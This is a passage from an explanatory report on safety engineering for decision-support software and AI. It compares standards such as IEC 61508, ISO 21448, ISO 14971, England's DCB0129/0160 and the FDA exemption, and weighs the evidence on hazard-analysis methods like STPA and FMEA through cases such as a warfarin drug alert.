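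A general-purpose model has too many uses to assess them all. Khlaaf points out that aviation authorities approve a particular design for particular conditions rather than certifying vehicles in general, and she sees no reason to start with the impossible task of evaluating a model for everything. Her approach is sensible for a company that sells a product for dermatologists, but it works less well for a chat window, because people can type anything into it. A manufacturer can program a car to drive itself only on motorways, but a notice that ChatGPT Health is not for diagnosis does not stop people from using it for diagnosis.

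The ratings are a weaker part of the proposal. Khlaaf calls estimating the likelihood of each hazard an open problem outside her paper's scope, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Her worksheet can therefore identify hazards, but it can't yet rank them reliably. She recommends combining it with other methods, including STPA.

She also wants the domain to specify the purpose of any human in the loop. She uses a list from three legal scholars, which distinguishes people who are there to correct errors, to take responsibility, to slow the process down, or merely to be a "warm body". The dermatologists in Chanda and colleagues' study were correcting errors, and had the sources in front of them. Kroll and colleagues describe a worse arrangement, in which a chatbot recommends a medicine that the patient mustn't take and the hospital blames the nurse for not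 noticing. The nurse is held responsible for the mistake but may not have had the time or information to prevent it.

### What tests of the model can establish

Developers mostly test the model by itself. They use *benchmarks*, standard sets of questions, and *red-teaming*, in which testers try to provoke harmful replies. They also train the model to behave as they intend. Kroll and colleagues argue that all of this is work on a component. A model's scores for accuracy, bias or even "safety" describe only the model, but harm also depends on the people and organizations around it. Kroll and colleagues add that a large model looks like one simple part, but developers have built a great many data sources and human decisions into it.

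The Oxford trial is good evidence for this view. A benchmark would have recorded the models' score of 94.9 percent, but no one could have told from that score that people using the models would identify the condition about a third of the time. OpenAI's 600,000 ratings have the same limitation. They are a serious effort to improve the models' answers, but the company has published no data on what happened to patients who received those answers.

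However, Kroll and colleagues accept the first step of a good reply when they call such properties "necessary for responsible design". Some hazards are common to many uses. A model that invents telephone numbers is dangerous to a patient, a stranded driver and a victim of domestic violence, and its developer can find and reduce the problem once for all of them. A small clinic could hardly do that itself. If everybody waited for an assessment of each use, the same fault would turn up separately in thousands of places, usually after somebody had relied on it.

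Model tests can't establish that a use is safe, but a poor score can be enough to rule it out. The Oxford models scored 56.3 percent on urgency when tested without participants, which was reason enough not to let them direct patients to care.

Testing the model can also help with the problem of reviewers being swayed. In the dermatology study, CORA was right about 93 percent of the time when most of the doctors who checked a question thought a source supported its answer, and 66 percent of the time when they didn't. Before release, developers could measure how often a system cites a source that appears to support a wrong answer, and try to reduce that number. They would still need to include doctors in the experiment to learn how many of those wrong answers doctors accept.

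The remaining disagreement is largely about money and authority. Kroll and colleagues think AI companies spend too much on technical fixes and give too little power to the people who study how organizations go wrong. They ask what use a voluntary test is if a company's leaders routinely release products that fail it. Their preferred example is how large internet companies keep their websites running. Managers agree in advance how much downtime they will tolerate, and engineers can delay new features once a service exceeds that limit. Leaders can usually overrule the engineers, but the companies deliberately make this difficult. A company could set a similar limit for health advice, based on how often users choose the wrong action, but it would have to test the product with people to know whether it had exceeded the limit.

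## What safety standards already require beyond failure

The standards that safety engineers work under require them to look for more than broken parts. Some count a bad requirement as a kind of failure, and others require a search for harm that occurs while everything works. Engineers can therefore answer the criticism that they look only for broken parts, though the criticism does apply to FMEA and, to some extent, fault trees, which are methods rather than standards. This answer is weaker for decision support, because most of these standards cover machinery, vehicles or medical devices, and a score on an official's screen is usually none of those.

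### Bad requirements as failures

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic systems that keep equipment safe, such as a controller that shuts down an overheating reactor. The definitions for the standard (IEC, 1997) list human error in the safety requirements as the first example of a cause of systematic failures. The 2010 edition, the source of Electropedia's entry, has the same core definition. Ron Bell therefore followed the standard when, in the ILO Encyclopaedia, he counted specification errors as systematic faults.

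A requirement can also describe behaviour to avoid, and the IEC counts any occurrence of that behaviour as a failure. Suppose the hospital in the hypothetical drug-checker example had required that no alert delay an urgent order by more than an hour. A two-hour delay would then be a failure, with its own row on the FMEA worksheet.

Some evidence suggests that the committee was right to include requirements. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), analysed 34 incidents involving industrial control systems. Inadequate specification was the primary cause of 44 percent of them, compared with 15 percent for design and implementation, according to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*. These were actual incidents, whereas the spacecraft errors that Lutz studied were mistakes that testers caught. But the sample is small, and HSE's *Out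 of control* (2003) carries over the analysis unchanged from a 1995 edition, so the incidents predate IEC 61508 and can't show whether it has helped.

Classifying a bad requirement as a failure obliges engineers to look for it but gives them no method for finding it. Even validation may not reveal it. IEC defines software validation more narrowly than usual, as confirming that the software satisfies its safety requirements specification, so a program that correctly implements a bad specification passes.

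The standard relies on earlier steps to catch the mistake. Part 1 requires an analysis of hazards in all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including faults and misuse, before anyone writes the safety requirements. The definitions also mention *animation*, which simulates the specified system's behavior so that people can recognize a wrong requirement more easily. Both steps can work well, but only if someone involved knows what the requirement should be.

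### Starting from the hazard

The US Department of Defense has a system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E (2012), separate from its FMEA instructions, which did not apply to software. The standard defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that could lead to death, injury or other loss, without mentioning failure. Engineers identify the hazards, rate each by severity and probability, and reduce the risks in a fixed order of preference. The first choice is a design that removes the hazard. Warning devices come fourth out of five, ahead only of signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

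Software failures have no predictable rate, so for software the standard replaces probability with the degree of control the software has. The first of five categories is software that controls dangerous hardware on its own. The second, which would probably include TCAS, is software that displays information an operator must act on immediately. Most decision support would fall into the fourth category, "influential" software, which provides safety-related information for decisions but does not require the operator to act to avoid an accident.

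The combination of category and severity determines how much work the developers must do. If influential software could contribute to a death, they must analyse its requirements and architecture and test it in depth for safety, but they don't have to analyse the detailed design or the code. Skipping those two steps is sensible for harm without failure, since a code review would not find a bad requirement. If the worst outcome is one step less severe, such as a permanent partial disability, they only have to do safety testing, so they can also skip the requirements analysis, which is the step most likely to help.

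ISO 14971 (2019), the international standard on risk management for medical devices, requires manufacturers to identify known and foreseeable hazards in "both normal and fault conditions", considering the device's intended use and any misuse they can reasonably foresee. The analysis must therefore include hazards from a device that works exactly as its maker intended.

Another clause of ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to check whether a safeguard they have added creates new hazards or makes existing ones worse. The nearly compulsory drug alert in Philadelphia was a safeguard against bleeding, but it created a new hazard by delaying treatment. An analyst following this clause would have had to consider what happens to a patient whose order the alert blocks.

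### Road vehicles that work as intended

Even if a requirement error already counts as a failure, the car industry had a reason to add another standard. Its existing one, ISO 26262, adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. Johnsen, Dodig Crnkovic and colleagues describe it in *Risk-based Decision-making Fallacies* as addressing hazards caused by malfunctions of a vehicle's hardware and software. In ISO 26262, a malfunction is a departure from the design intent, so an engineer who followed the standard could leave out a hazard that the intent itself created.

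*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) traces this to the field's early history, when engineers concentrated on failures and implicitly assumed that a system working as intended was safe. That assumption became harder to defend once vehicles began to interpret their surroundings and make their own decisions. The paper adds that the car industry "had perhaps overlooked the issue", which implies that other industries had paid it more attention.

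The automotive standard ISO 21448 (2022) covers the *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from a function that is inadequate even though nothing has malfunctioned. Zhao's essay on Chinese safety terminology, *此安全非彼安全* (2026), gives the example of a vehicle's perception system that has no random hardware fault but is dangerous because of its performance limits.

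The standard covers several causes of such risk. The specification may be insufficient, for example because nobody decided what the car should do when a police officer waves it through a red light. A sensor or algorithm may have performance limits, as when a camera cannot make out lane markings against a low sun. A driver may misuse the function in a foreseeable way, for example by watching a film while the car is steered by an assistance system that requires the driver's attention.

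Engineers sort driving scenarios by whether anyone knows about them and whether they are hazardous.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Confirm that the function copes | Change the design, or restrict where and how people can use it |
| Unknown | No harm, but nobody knows that yet | Search by testing, simulation and monitoring on the road |

The aim is to make both hazardous groups acceptably small. The TCAS reversal flaw would have moved from the unknown group to the known one before the Überlingen collision, and from then on it would have required a design change.

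Unknown hazards are hard to eliminate by testing. If a scenario arises in a fraction f of drives, the probability that it never appears in n independent test drives is

P(never seen) = (1 − f)ⁿ

If a scenario arises once in 10,000 drives, 10,000 test drives have a 37 percent chance of missing it. If there are 100 different hazardous scenarios, each this rare, the tests will miss about 37 of them, and together these will arise about once in every 270 drives. Tripling the number of test drives reduces the expected number missed to about five. Even these figures assume that the testers recognize a hazard when they see one, which in Philadelphia required a separate check on the patients.

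Calling requirement errors failures was not enough, partly because IEC 61508 works best when engineers can write down what a safe system must do. Nobody can list everything a car may meet on the road, so ISO 21448 also requires developers to search for situations they left out. According to McDermid and colleagues, the purpose is to reduce uncertainty about an environment that people can only partly know. A hospital ward is also such an environment, but ISO 21448 applies only to road vehicles.

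### Standards for AI

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends this work to AI components in production vehicles. It covers dangerous behaviour caused by systematic errors, random hardware errors and "output insufficiencies". The last category is the most relevant to software that works correctly but causes harm. For example, a pedestrian detector that misses one person in 10,000 may contain no mistake that a programmer could find and correct, but its output is still not good enough for safe driving.

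The document is a publicly available specification, a step short of a full international standard. ISO has marked it for revision since 10 February 2026, according to its catalogue entry, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). On 7 October 2026 ISO registered two parts of a full standard as new projects, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* on definitions and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* on general requirements, but neither is likely to become binding soon.

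Outside the car industry, the main document is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report that informs developers but sets no requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards' identical edition, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), lists "vague specifications" as a risk factor and the lack of a specification written in advance as an obstacle to testing. Language models that give health advice also lack such a specification.

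The introduction to the report also warns about models that keep learning. New data can reinforce common cases until the model neglects rare but critical ones, and each update moves the model further from the version engineers tested.

The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn this information into requirements, with separate parts for guidance and examples. In June 2026 ISO still listed all three parts as committee drafts. The comment period for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* had closed on 11 April. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, the requirements cover AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. Developers are meant to use them alongside the existing functional safety standards.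 A hospital's mortality score would therefore fall outside the requirements unless somebody first decided that it performed a safety function.

An AI tool that drafts a hazard analysis for engineers is itself decision-support software. An annex to the draft covers how to qualify such tools. Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that qualifying the tool is not enough, because an engineer who reads its list of hazards first will spend her time checking that list instead of looking for what it omits. He recommends that people and the AI analyse the system separately and then combine their results. He bases his argument on a mathematical model, not an experiment.

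### England's standards for health software

Two safety standards that cover decision support in English hospitals require a search for foreseeable hazards to patients in both normal and fault conditions, as ISO 14971 does. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT systems and DCB0160 to the organizations that deploy them. Manufacturers and deploying organizations must each appoint a *clinical safety officer*, a registered clinician with training in risk management, and keep a log of hazards and the measures taken against them. They must also produce a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. These duties are from the 2018 versions of the standards, which NHS England has since been reviewing.

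The division into two standards makes sense for decision support because a manufacturer can explain how its alert works, but only the hospital knows who will be on duty when the alert appears. McDermid and colleagues describe the same difficulty in the car industry, where an electric motor had to be analysed without knowing which vehicle it would go into. Some vehicles would have a motor for each wheel, and others only one or two at the back. Covering every arrangement was more complex than analysing an actual design. The maker of a drug alert faces hundreds of different hospital arrangements, and DCB0160 requires each hospital to examine its own.

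Hospitals could still write a safety case mainly to justify a system they have already bought. McDermid and colleagues discuss a proposal that might help, though they apply it to advanced AI. The developer presents a safety case, a separate team presents a "risk case" against it, and a regulator hears both. For a kidney alert, the separate team would have to argue that a correct pop-up could kill a patient.

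McDermid and colleagues think the established approach has worked well in healthcare, including for hospitals' growing use of decision support. They give no figures, and accident reports would not supply them, because people rarely recognize a delayed antibiotic as a software accident.

### Decision support outside US device rules

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. In 2016 Congress removed certain decision-support software from the legal definition of a device, provided that it meets four conditions:

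- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as test results or guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or makes recommendations on them.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

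The FDA explains these conditions in guidance it finalized in 2022 and revised in January 2026. To meet the fourth condition, developers should describe in plain language the software's purpose, its inputs, how it reaches its recommendations, the data behind it and its known limitations. The agency doubts that a professional making an urgent decision has time to review this information.

In its earlier guidance, the FDA expected exempt software to offer a choice of options. In the 2026 revision, it says it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

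The test of independent review gives some protection against wrong advice, though the dermatology experiment suggests that this protection is weaker than it looks. The test does little about correct advice that leads to harm. Drug-interaction warnings pass the test easily because their rules are simple to review, and the FDA gives them as an example of software that is not a device. The exemption might not cover Philadelphia's hard stop, because holding up an order arguably goes beyond recommending, but the test does not consider whether treatment is delayed.

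Since February 2026, the FDA's quality rules for devices have incorporated an international standard that requires risk management. Device law does not impose this duty on the maker of an exempt program, so it does not require anyone to consider how the program might harm patients when it works correctly.

The exemption covers only software that advises professionals. A chatbot that diagnosed patients directly would not qualify. But software is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical use, so a notice that a chatbot is "not for diagnosis" may help keep it outside the rules.

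### Three cases and the requirements that fit them

For each of three earlier cases, an existing standard contains wording that would have led an analyst to the right question, but that standard did not apply.

| Case | Requirement that fits | Question it raises | Why it did not apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney-injury alerts | DCB0160: hazards in normal conditions | What could a correct pop-up do to a patient? | The hospitals were American |
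| Cost-based care score | ISO 21448: insufficient specification | Is cost a good stand-in for need in every group? | It covers road vehicles |
| Robodebt | IEC 61508: foreseeable circumstances | What if someone's income is uneven? | There was no equipment to keep safe |

An analyst could have listed distraction and unnecessary treatment as hazards of the kidney alerts. She could hardly have predicted the unexplained deaths at two small hospitals, but the clause would have been useful if it had led the hospitals to monitor deaths separately at each site. American device law would probably not have helped, because a doctor can easily check the rise in creatinine that triggers the alert.

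The score that predicted cost instead of need falls outside device law for a different reason. The 2016 act also excludes administrative software, such as software for analysing past claims to predict future use of care or for managing the health of populations. The score closely fits this description. Congress was evidently thinking of business planning, but the hospital used the prediction to decide which patients would get a nurse.

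No safety standard of this kind covered Robodebt, which raised debts by averaging people's yearly incomes. IEC 61508 covers physical injury and damage to health, property or the environment. False debts fall under none of these, although the distress they caused might. The question about uneven incomes was also less useful for Robodebt than in the other two cases, because government lawyers had in effect already asked it.

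### Wording, scope, practice and enforcement

The gaps in these standards' wording are fairly small. IEC 61508 could state more plainly that validation should test the specification itself. The FDA could ask developers of exempt software to consider what happens when professionals follow correct advice, or when they mean to act on it and forget. Committees could make such changes by adopting ISO 14971's phrase about normal conditions.

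The larger problem is that the best provisions apply to industries that do not include most decision support. McDermid and colleagues point out that regulators have neither the legal powers nor the capacity to look beyond their own fields. They suggest that national AI regulators handle uses that fall outside every field and share what they learn with the other regulators. Those lessons would help where a specialist regulator exists, but welfare agencies, which have auditors, ombudsmen and courts, usually have no safety regulator to receive them.

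Applying the standards in full to all decision-support software would be a mistake. A full safety case for a program that suggests appointment times, for example, would waste a week of a clinician's time. MIL-STD-882E offers a better model because it bases the amount of safety work on the possible harm and on how much control the software has. For decision support, that measure of control would have to account for how people use the software in practice, since an officer who always follows a score gives it nearly as much control as an automatic system has.

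Even where a standard applies, somebody must judge which risks are acceptable. ISO 26262 defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts", and Johnsen and colleagues complain that functional safety standards offer little guidance on avoiding bad judgments of this kind. They want developers to state each remaining risk, justify it and plan to reduce it. This would be especially valuable for decision support, where the organization that accepts the risk is rarely the one harmed. A written justification would at least give patients and claimants something to challenge.

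Engineers already knew about the TCAS reversal flaw, and better wording does little about known hazards. A deadline for correcting them might have helped, but it would have to leave time for testing, because a hasty change to collision-avoidance software could also kill people.

Enforcement in England has mostly been internal. A hospital's own clinical safety officer approves its safety case, and no outside body has to approve it before the software is used. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows ministers to bind health IT suppliers to information standards and publicly censure those that do not comply. These powers would make it riskier for a supplier to have no safety case. Someone who understands both the software and the ward would still have to judge whether the case contains the right hazards.

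## A hazard analysis that does not start from failure, and how well it works

ISO 14971 and ISO 21448 require engineers to look for hazards in products that work as intended. *System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, or STPA, which Nancy Leveson has been developing since about 2004, is designed to find them. The evidence indicates that STPA and the older methods each find some hazards that the other misses. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) claims more than this evidence supports, namely that in every comparison STPA found everything the older methods found and more, at much lower cost.

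### Safety as a control problem

STPA is based on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), Leveson's set of assumptions about how accidents happen. Engineers who use fault trees and FMEA assume that one failure leads to another in a chain, so they try to break the chain. Leveson instead assumes that an accident happens when nothing keeps the system's behaviour within safe limits. This can happen because a part breaks or because two working parts interact badly.

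Leveson and Thomas illustrate the difference with a flight simulator at the University of Graz. Its pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted well in real aircraft. The simulator's software left out the slight dip of the nose that pilots feel when an aircraft comes to a stop, so they braked harder and longer than necessary. An engineer who looked only at the pedals would have fitted stronger ones or blamed the pilots, but the best solution was to add the dip to the software.

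The basic unit of STAMP is the *control loop*. A controller, which may be a person, a program or an organization, acts on a process and receives feedback about it. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) lists what a controller needs: a goal that includes the safety limits, a way to affect the process, a way to observe it, and a *process model*, which represents how the process works and what state it is in. Many accidents happen because this model is wrong. For example, the process model in the Mars lander's software wrongly placed the spacecraft on the ground.

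Leveson interprets control broadly enough to include valve interlocks, training courses, laws and insurance premiums. This makes STAMP suitable for hospitals and welfare offices, but also hard to refute. Analysts can describe almost any accident afterwards as a loss of control, so a convincing STAMP account of a past accident is weak evidence that the method would have prevented it.

### The four steps

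The analyst first asks the people with a stake in the system what they cannot accept losing, such as lives, money or privacy, and then lists the hazards that could lead to these losses. Each hazard must be a state of the whole system that its designers or operators can do something about. "Brake failure" does not qualify because it is a possible cause of a hazard, nor does "aircraft in flight", because an aircraft has to fly. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten hazards at this stage. Reversing each hazard gives a safety constraint, so "aircraft violate minimum separation" becomes "aircraft must satisfy minimum separation".

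The analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, by which actions, and with what feedback. Controllers with more authority go nearer the top.

**Unsafe control actions.** For each action in the diagram, she asks when it would lead to a hazard if the controller:

- did not give it
- gave it
- gave it too early, too late or in the wrong order
- stopped it too soon or applied it for too long

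The analyst records the controller, the action and the circumstances that make the action unsafe. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) uses the example of a spacecraft like the Mars lander, whose computer gives the command to disable the thruster while the spacecraft is in the air.

**Loss scenarios.** Finally, the analyst works out why a controller might take each unsafe action. The cause may be a failed part, but it may also be missing feedback, a wrong process model or a bad requirement. She also considers how a safe action might be given but not carried out.

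The military's FMEA instructions already include prompts similar to the questions in the third step. The main addition is the second question, about when an action would be harmful even though the controller gave it exactly as required.

### The warfarin alert as a control loop

The following exercise applies the steps to the Philadelphia drug alert, which blocked orders combining warfarin with a certain antibiotic. The alert's trial ended early because four patients had to wait for drugs they needed. Since this outcome is already known, the exercise shows how the steps work but not that an analyst in 2006 would have foreseen the delays.

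The loss is that a patient dies or is injured. Two hazards can lead to it:

- **Bleeding hazard:** a patient takes both drugs when the risk of bleeding outweighs the benefit.
- **Delay hazard:** a patient goes without a drug that he needs promptly.

A team installing an alert to prevent bleeding could easily leave out the delay hazard. If the team wrote the loss as "a patient bleeds to death", that hazard would not lead to the loss and so would never enter the analysis. Leveson and Thomas's rule that losses should not mention specific causes partly protects against this.

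An order normally travels round the following loop:

prescriber → alert program → pharmacist → patient → prescriber

The last arrow is the prescriber's observation of the patient. The controllers in the loop have these actions and feedback:

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Alert program | Block or release an order | The order, the patient's recorded drugs, any reason the prescriber enters |
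| Prescriber | Order or cancel a drug, enter a reason, call the pharmacist | The block on the screen, the patient's condition |
| Pharmacist | Lift the block, supply the drug | The prescriber's call |

The table shows two gaps. The pharmacist does not hear about a blocked order unless the prescriber calls, and the program receives no information about whether the patient is still waiting.

It matters that the program appears as a controller. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, point out that an alert is feedback if clinicians are free to ignore it, but works as a controller if they have to follow it. The hospitals' older alerts were feedback. The new one could delay a patient's treatment, so it would have needed a new analysis even if its wording had been the same.

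The four questions can now be applied to the program's main action, blocking the order.

| Question | Example of an unsafe action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The program does not block the antibiotic because another clinic prescribed the warfarin and it is missing from the record | Bleeding |
| Given when harmful | The program blocks the antibiotic for a patient with a serious infection that it treats best | Delay |
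| Wrong time or order | The program blocks the new antibiotic after the prescriber has cancelled the old one, so the patient gets neither | Delay |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The program keeps the block in place overnight because nobody has called the pharmacist | Delay |

The program follows its rule in every row. The analyst would then ask the same questions about the prescriber and the pharmacist, and would find, for example, that the prescriber might not call when the patient needs the drug.

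### From scenarios to requirements

The block can stay in place overnight for several reasons. The prescriber may forget to call the pharmacist, as Strom suspected, or she may assume that the pharmacist will call her, as used to happen. In that case her process model is wrong, because the pharmacist has never heard of the order. She may also call and get the block lifted, but not realize that the program requires her to enter the order again.

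These scenarios suggest several requirements:

1. A prescriber who states that the patient needs the drug urgently can release the order immediately, and a pharmacist reviews it soon afterwards.
2. The program notifies the pharmacist of any order that is still blocked after an hour.
3. The program keeps the patient's current antibiotic active until the new one is released.
4. When a pharmacist lifts a block, the order goes ahead without anyone entering it again.

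The first requirement conflicts with the purpose of the alert. Prescribers in the trial's control group went ahead with most of the orders they were warned about. If prescribers declared orders urgent just as readily, the fast override would undo most of the alert's effect. An analyst should therefore treat the override as a new control action and ask the four questions about it too. One answer would be for the hospital to track how often prescribers use the override and how often the pharmacist agrees.

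STPA doesn't supply the one-hour limit in the second requirement. A doctor who knows how quickly these infections worsen would have to choose it.

### Comparisons by the developers

Much of the favourable evidence for STPA comes from its developers. Ishimatsu and colleagues (2014), a team that included Leveson and Thomas, compared it with the fault tree analysis used to certify a Japanese cargo spacecraft. They concluded that STPA identified all the causes in the fault trees, plus others involving software and system design. Another team that included Leveson and Thomas applied STPA to a procedure for changing altitude over the ocean and found 19 safety requirements that were missing from two official analyses.

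These comparisons show that STPA can add useful items to an existing analysis. But a second careful analysis with any method would probably add some, and people who have spent years developing a method are likely to apply it unusually well. Leveson and Thomas also say that analysts who had not been told about an accident sometimes found its cause only with STPA. That is the right kind of test for foresight, but they refer readers to workshop presentations for details of the comparisons.

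### An experiment with students

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA, FMEA and fault trees at the University of Stuttgart. The researchers randomly divided 21 engineering and computing students into three groups of seven. The groups analysed software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and the TCAS collision-avoidance system. Every group used each method once, on a different system each time, after two hours of training in that method. The members then combined their results into one list of safety requirements.

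| Average result | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all requirements listed | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of requirement types covered | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Time taken | 88 minutes | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |

STPA produced statistically significantly more requirements than FMEA (p = 0.021) and fault trees (p = 0.001). It also took significantly longer. The students did not find any of the methods significantly easier to use or understand than the others.

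Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the figure in the first row "recall", which usually means the share of the right answers that somebody finds. They had no list of right answers and instead divided the number of requirements from each method by the total from all three. The three averages add up to 100 percent, so either no two methods found the same requirement, which is hard to believe, or the total includes duplicates. The figure therefore measures how long the lists were, not how many of the real hazards the students found.

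STPA produced about 36 percent more requirements than FMEA but took 23 percent more time, so its advantage per hour was only about 10 percent.

The comparison depends on only nine lists, three for each method, written by students with little experience of safety analysis. It is also not fully independent, because Abdulkhaleq's dissertation developed a safety engineering approach based on STPA. Still, the students did not know the hypotheses, and because every group used every method, differences in ability between the groups are unlikely to explain the whole result.

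### A case study with two analysts

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applies both methods to a system that warns a driver of a likely collision and brakes automatically if the driver does not respond. The researchers had not helped develop STPA, and they undertook the study partly because earlier comparisons had come from people who had. Sulaman applied STPA, and Beer, who had long experience in industry, applied FMEA without reading Sulaman's analysis. By their own estimate, the two analyses took about the same time.

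FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22. Some STPA hazards were broader, and two of them each matched two FMEA hazards. Counting each of those pairs as one hazard, 11 hazards appeared in both analyses, STPA alone found another 11, and FMEA alone found 8. (The researchers write that STPA alone found 9, but their table lists 11.) One of the hazards STPA missed was an attacker's device that imitates one of the car's sensors.

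This contradicts the claim that STPA always finds everything the older methods do. It also contradicts a common criticism of FMEA, since many of the hazards that only FMEA found involved software. Beer used a form of FMEA adapted to software, which covers incorrect behaviour as well as breakdowns. STPA better explained why hazards might arise, especially when communication between components was late or missing.

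Only one analyst used each method, so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the methods and how much from the analysts. Sulaman and colleagues sensibly conclude that the two methods complement each other.

For decision support, the most worrying result is that neither analysis found a hazard that the researchers classified as human error. They suggest this is because the system involves little human input, but its first function is to warn a driver, who may brake late, swerve, or come to ignore the warnings. The STPA analysts rated a missing warning as "negligible" because the automatic brakes would still work. A hospital alert usually has no automatic backup, so an analysis that gave the doctor as little attention as these gave the driver would miss many of the important hazards.

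### Applications to AI

Dobbe applies Leveson's ideas to AI used by governments and other organizations. He mainly argues that engineers can't make such a system safe by working on the model alone. For example, developers might remove a measurable bias from a model that predicts crime. If police already patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, they will still make more arrests there, and later models will learn from those arrests. The analysis would include this loop if it treated the police, as well as the model, as part of the system.

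He also applies the four needs of a controller to the Dutch childcare benefits affair. The system used illegitimate inputs, had no safeguards, and contained no information about what a false accusation would do to a family. Dobbe thinks officials would "naturally" have identified these hazards if they had included people's finances and health in their picture of the process. This seems too optimistic, because the authorities already had parents' complaints, and a diagram can't make officials act on them.

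Rismani and colleagues went further and performed the analysis on three AI systems:

- a Dutch model, still in development, that warns clinicians about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in premature babies
- an experimental Canadian program that sets insulin doses automatically
- programs that generate images from text, which artists use to plan videos

They found that the steps of STPA worked for all three but needed some adaptations, which they published as a guideline called PHASE. Analysts who follow it consider social losses, such as loss of privacy or creativity, as well as injuries. They also consider what happens when developers retrain a model or people find new uses for it, since its behaviour may then change faster than the safeguards around it.

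The sepsis model is the closest of the three to the hospital cases. One of its hazards is that a clinician misdiagnoses a baby because she does not understand why the alarm went off. Rismani and colleagues argue that an audit of the model's accuracy would miss this, because an accurate model could still mislead her. They are right, but an experienced nurse could probably have named the same hazard without STPA. The analysis helps more with finding where to fix the problem. Tracing the hazard back through the diagram could lead to missing training data, a poorly trained model, or a clinician who has not been taught what the alarm means.

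The study does not show that STPA finds more hazards in AI than other methods do, because the researchers did not compare it with any. The information they had also varied a lot. For the insulin program, the lead researcher met two specialists every month for eight months, but for the sepsis model she relied mainly on a published paper and a preliminary meeting with the developers. Experts and earlier research provided a check on the hazards, but such an analysis of an alert needs to cover clinicians' daily work on the ward.

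None of the three cases involves *agentic* AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Rismani and colleagues expect that mapping what people do and do not control would be useful there too. This is plausible, but a diagram drawn before the work begins may not include the tools or other programs that an agent ends up using.

### Ranking hazards without probabilities

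Standard STPA has no step for estimating how likely each scenario is, so a hospital that finds forty scenarios but can address only five needs some other way to choose among them. FMEA, by contrast, can produce a ranked list.

Leveson replies that probabilities for software and human decisions are mostly guesses. Sulaman and colleagues' FMEA provides some support for this. They scored each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiplied the scores. A fault in handing the brakes back to the driver scored 5 × 4 × 4 = 80. They rated the false sensor just as severe, but it scored only 5 × 1 × 3 = 15 because they judged an attack very unlikely. They acknowledge that the resulting number can mislead.

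Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking results by the losses they could cause. This works when one scenario could kill somebody and another would only waste time, but it doesn't help with the warfarin alert, where bleeding and delay can both kill. Deciding whether the block is worthwhile requires an estimate of how often each happens, and the only good source is a trial or careful monitoring. STPA can at least help identify what to monitor, such as how long each blocked order remains unresolved. A 2023 report on STPA by VTT, a Finnish research organization, includes a section on prioritizing results among its extensions, so users of the method evidently need a way to rank them too.

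### Analysts, completeness and effort

An STPA analysis depends heavily on the analyst. If the analyst had drawn the warfarin alert as information for the prescriber, she would never have asked when blocking an order is harmful. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that analysts' values and assumptions affect the result, and recommend that several people with different backgrounds work separately and compare their lists. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, says that people need instruction and practice with a qualified teacher to become proficient. FMEA and fault trees also depend on the analyst, so this is a reason to be cautious about all three methods, not to prefer the older two.

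No one can prove that an analysis is complete, although Leveson and Thomas write that including software and operators ensures that it covers "all potential causal factors in losses". The four questions cover the main ways a given action can be unsafe, but they apply only to actions in the diagram, and the analyst has to think of the circumstances herself. In the radiotherapy example, she would ask when withholding treatment is harmful, but she would not find the answer unless somebody on the team knew that fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation.

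The overlap between two analyses gives a rough idea of how much both have missed. In Sulaman and colleagues' study, with the matching pairs merged, FMEA found 19 hazards, and STPA found 11 of those, or 58 percent. If STPA found the same share of all the hazards there were, its 22 would imply a total of

22 / 0.58 = 38

The two methods together found 30 hazards, which would leave about 8 that neither found. The true number is probably higher, because hazards that are hard to find by one method are often hard to find by the other.

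*STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a more formal way to build scenarios, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly to let reviewers check whether any scenarios are missing. This should help people find missing scenarios for what is in the diagram, but it can't reveal a controller that was left out of the diagram.

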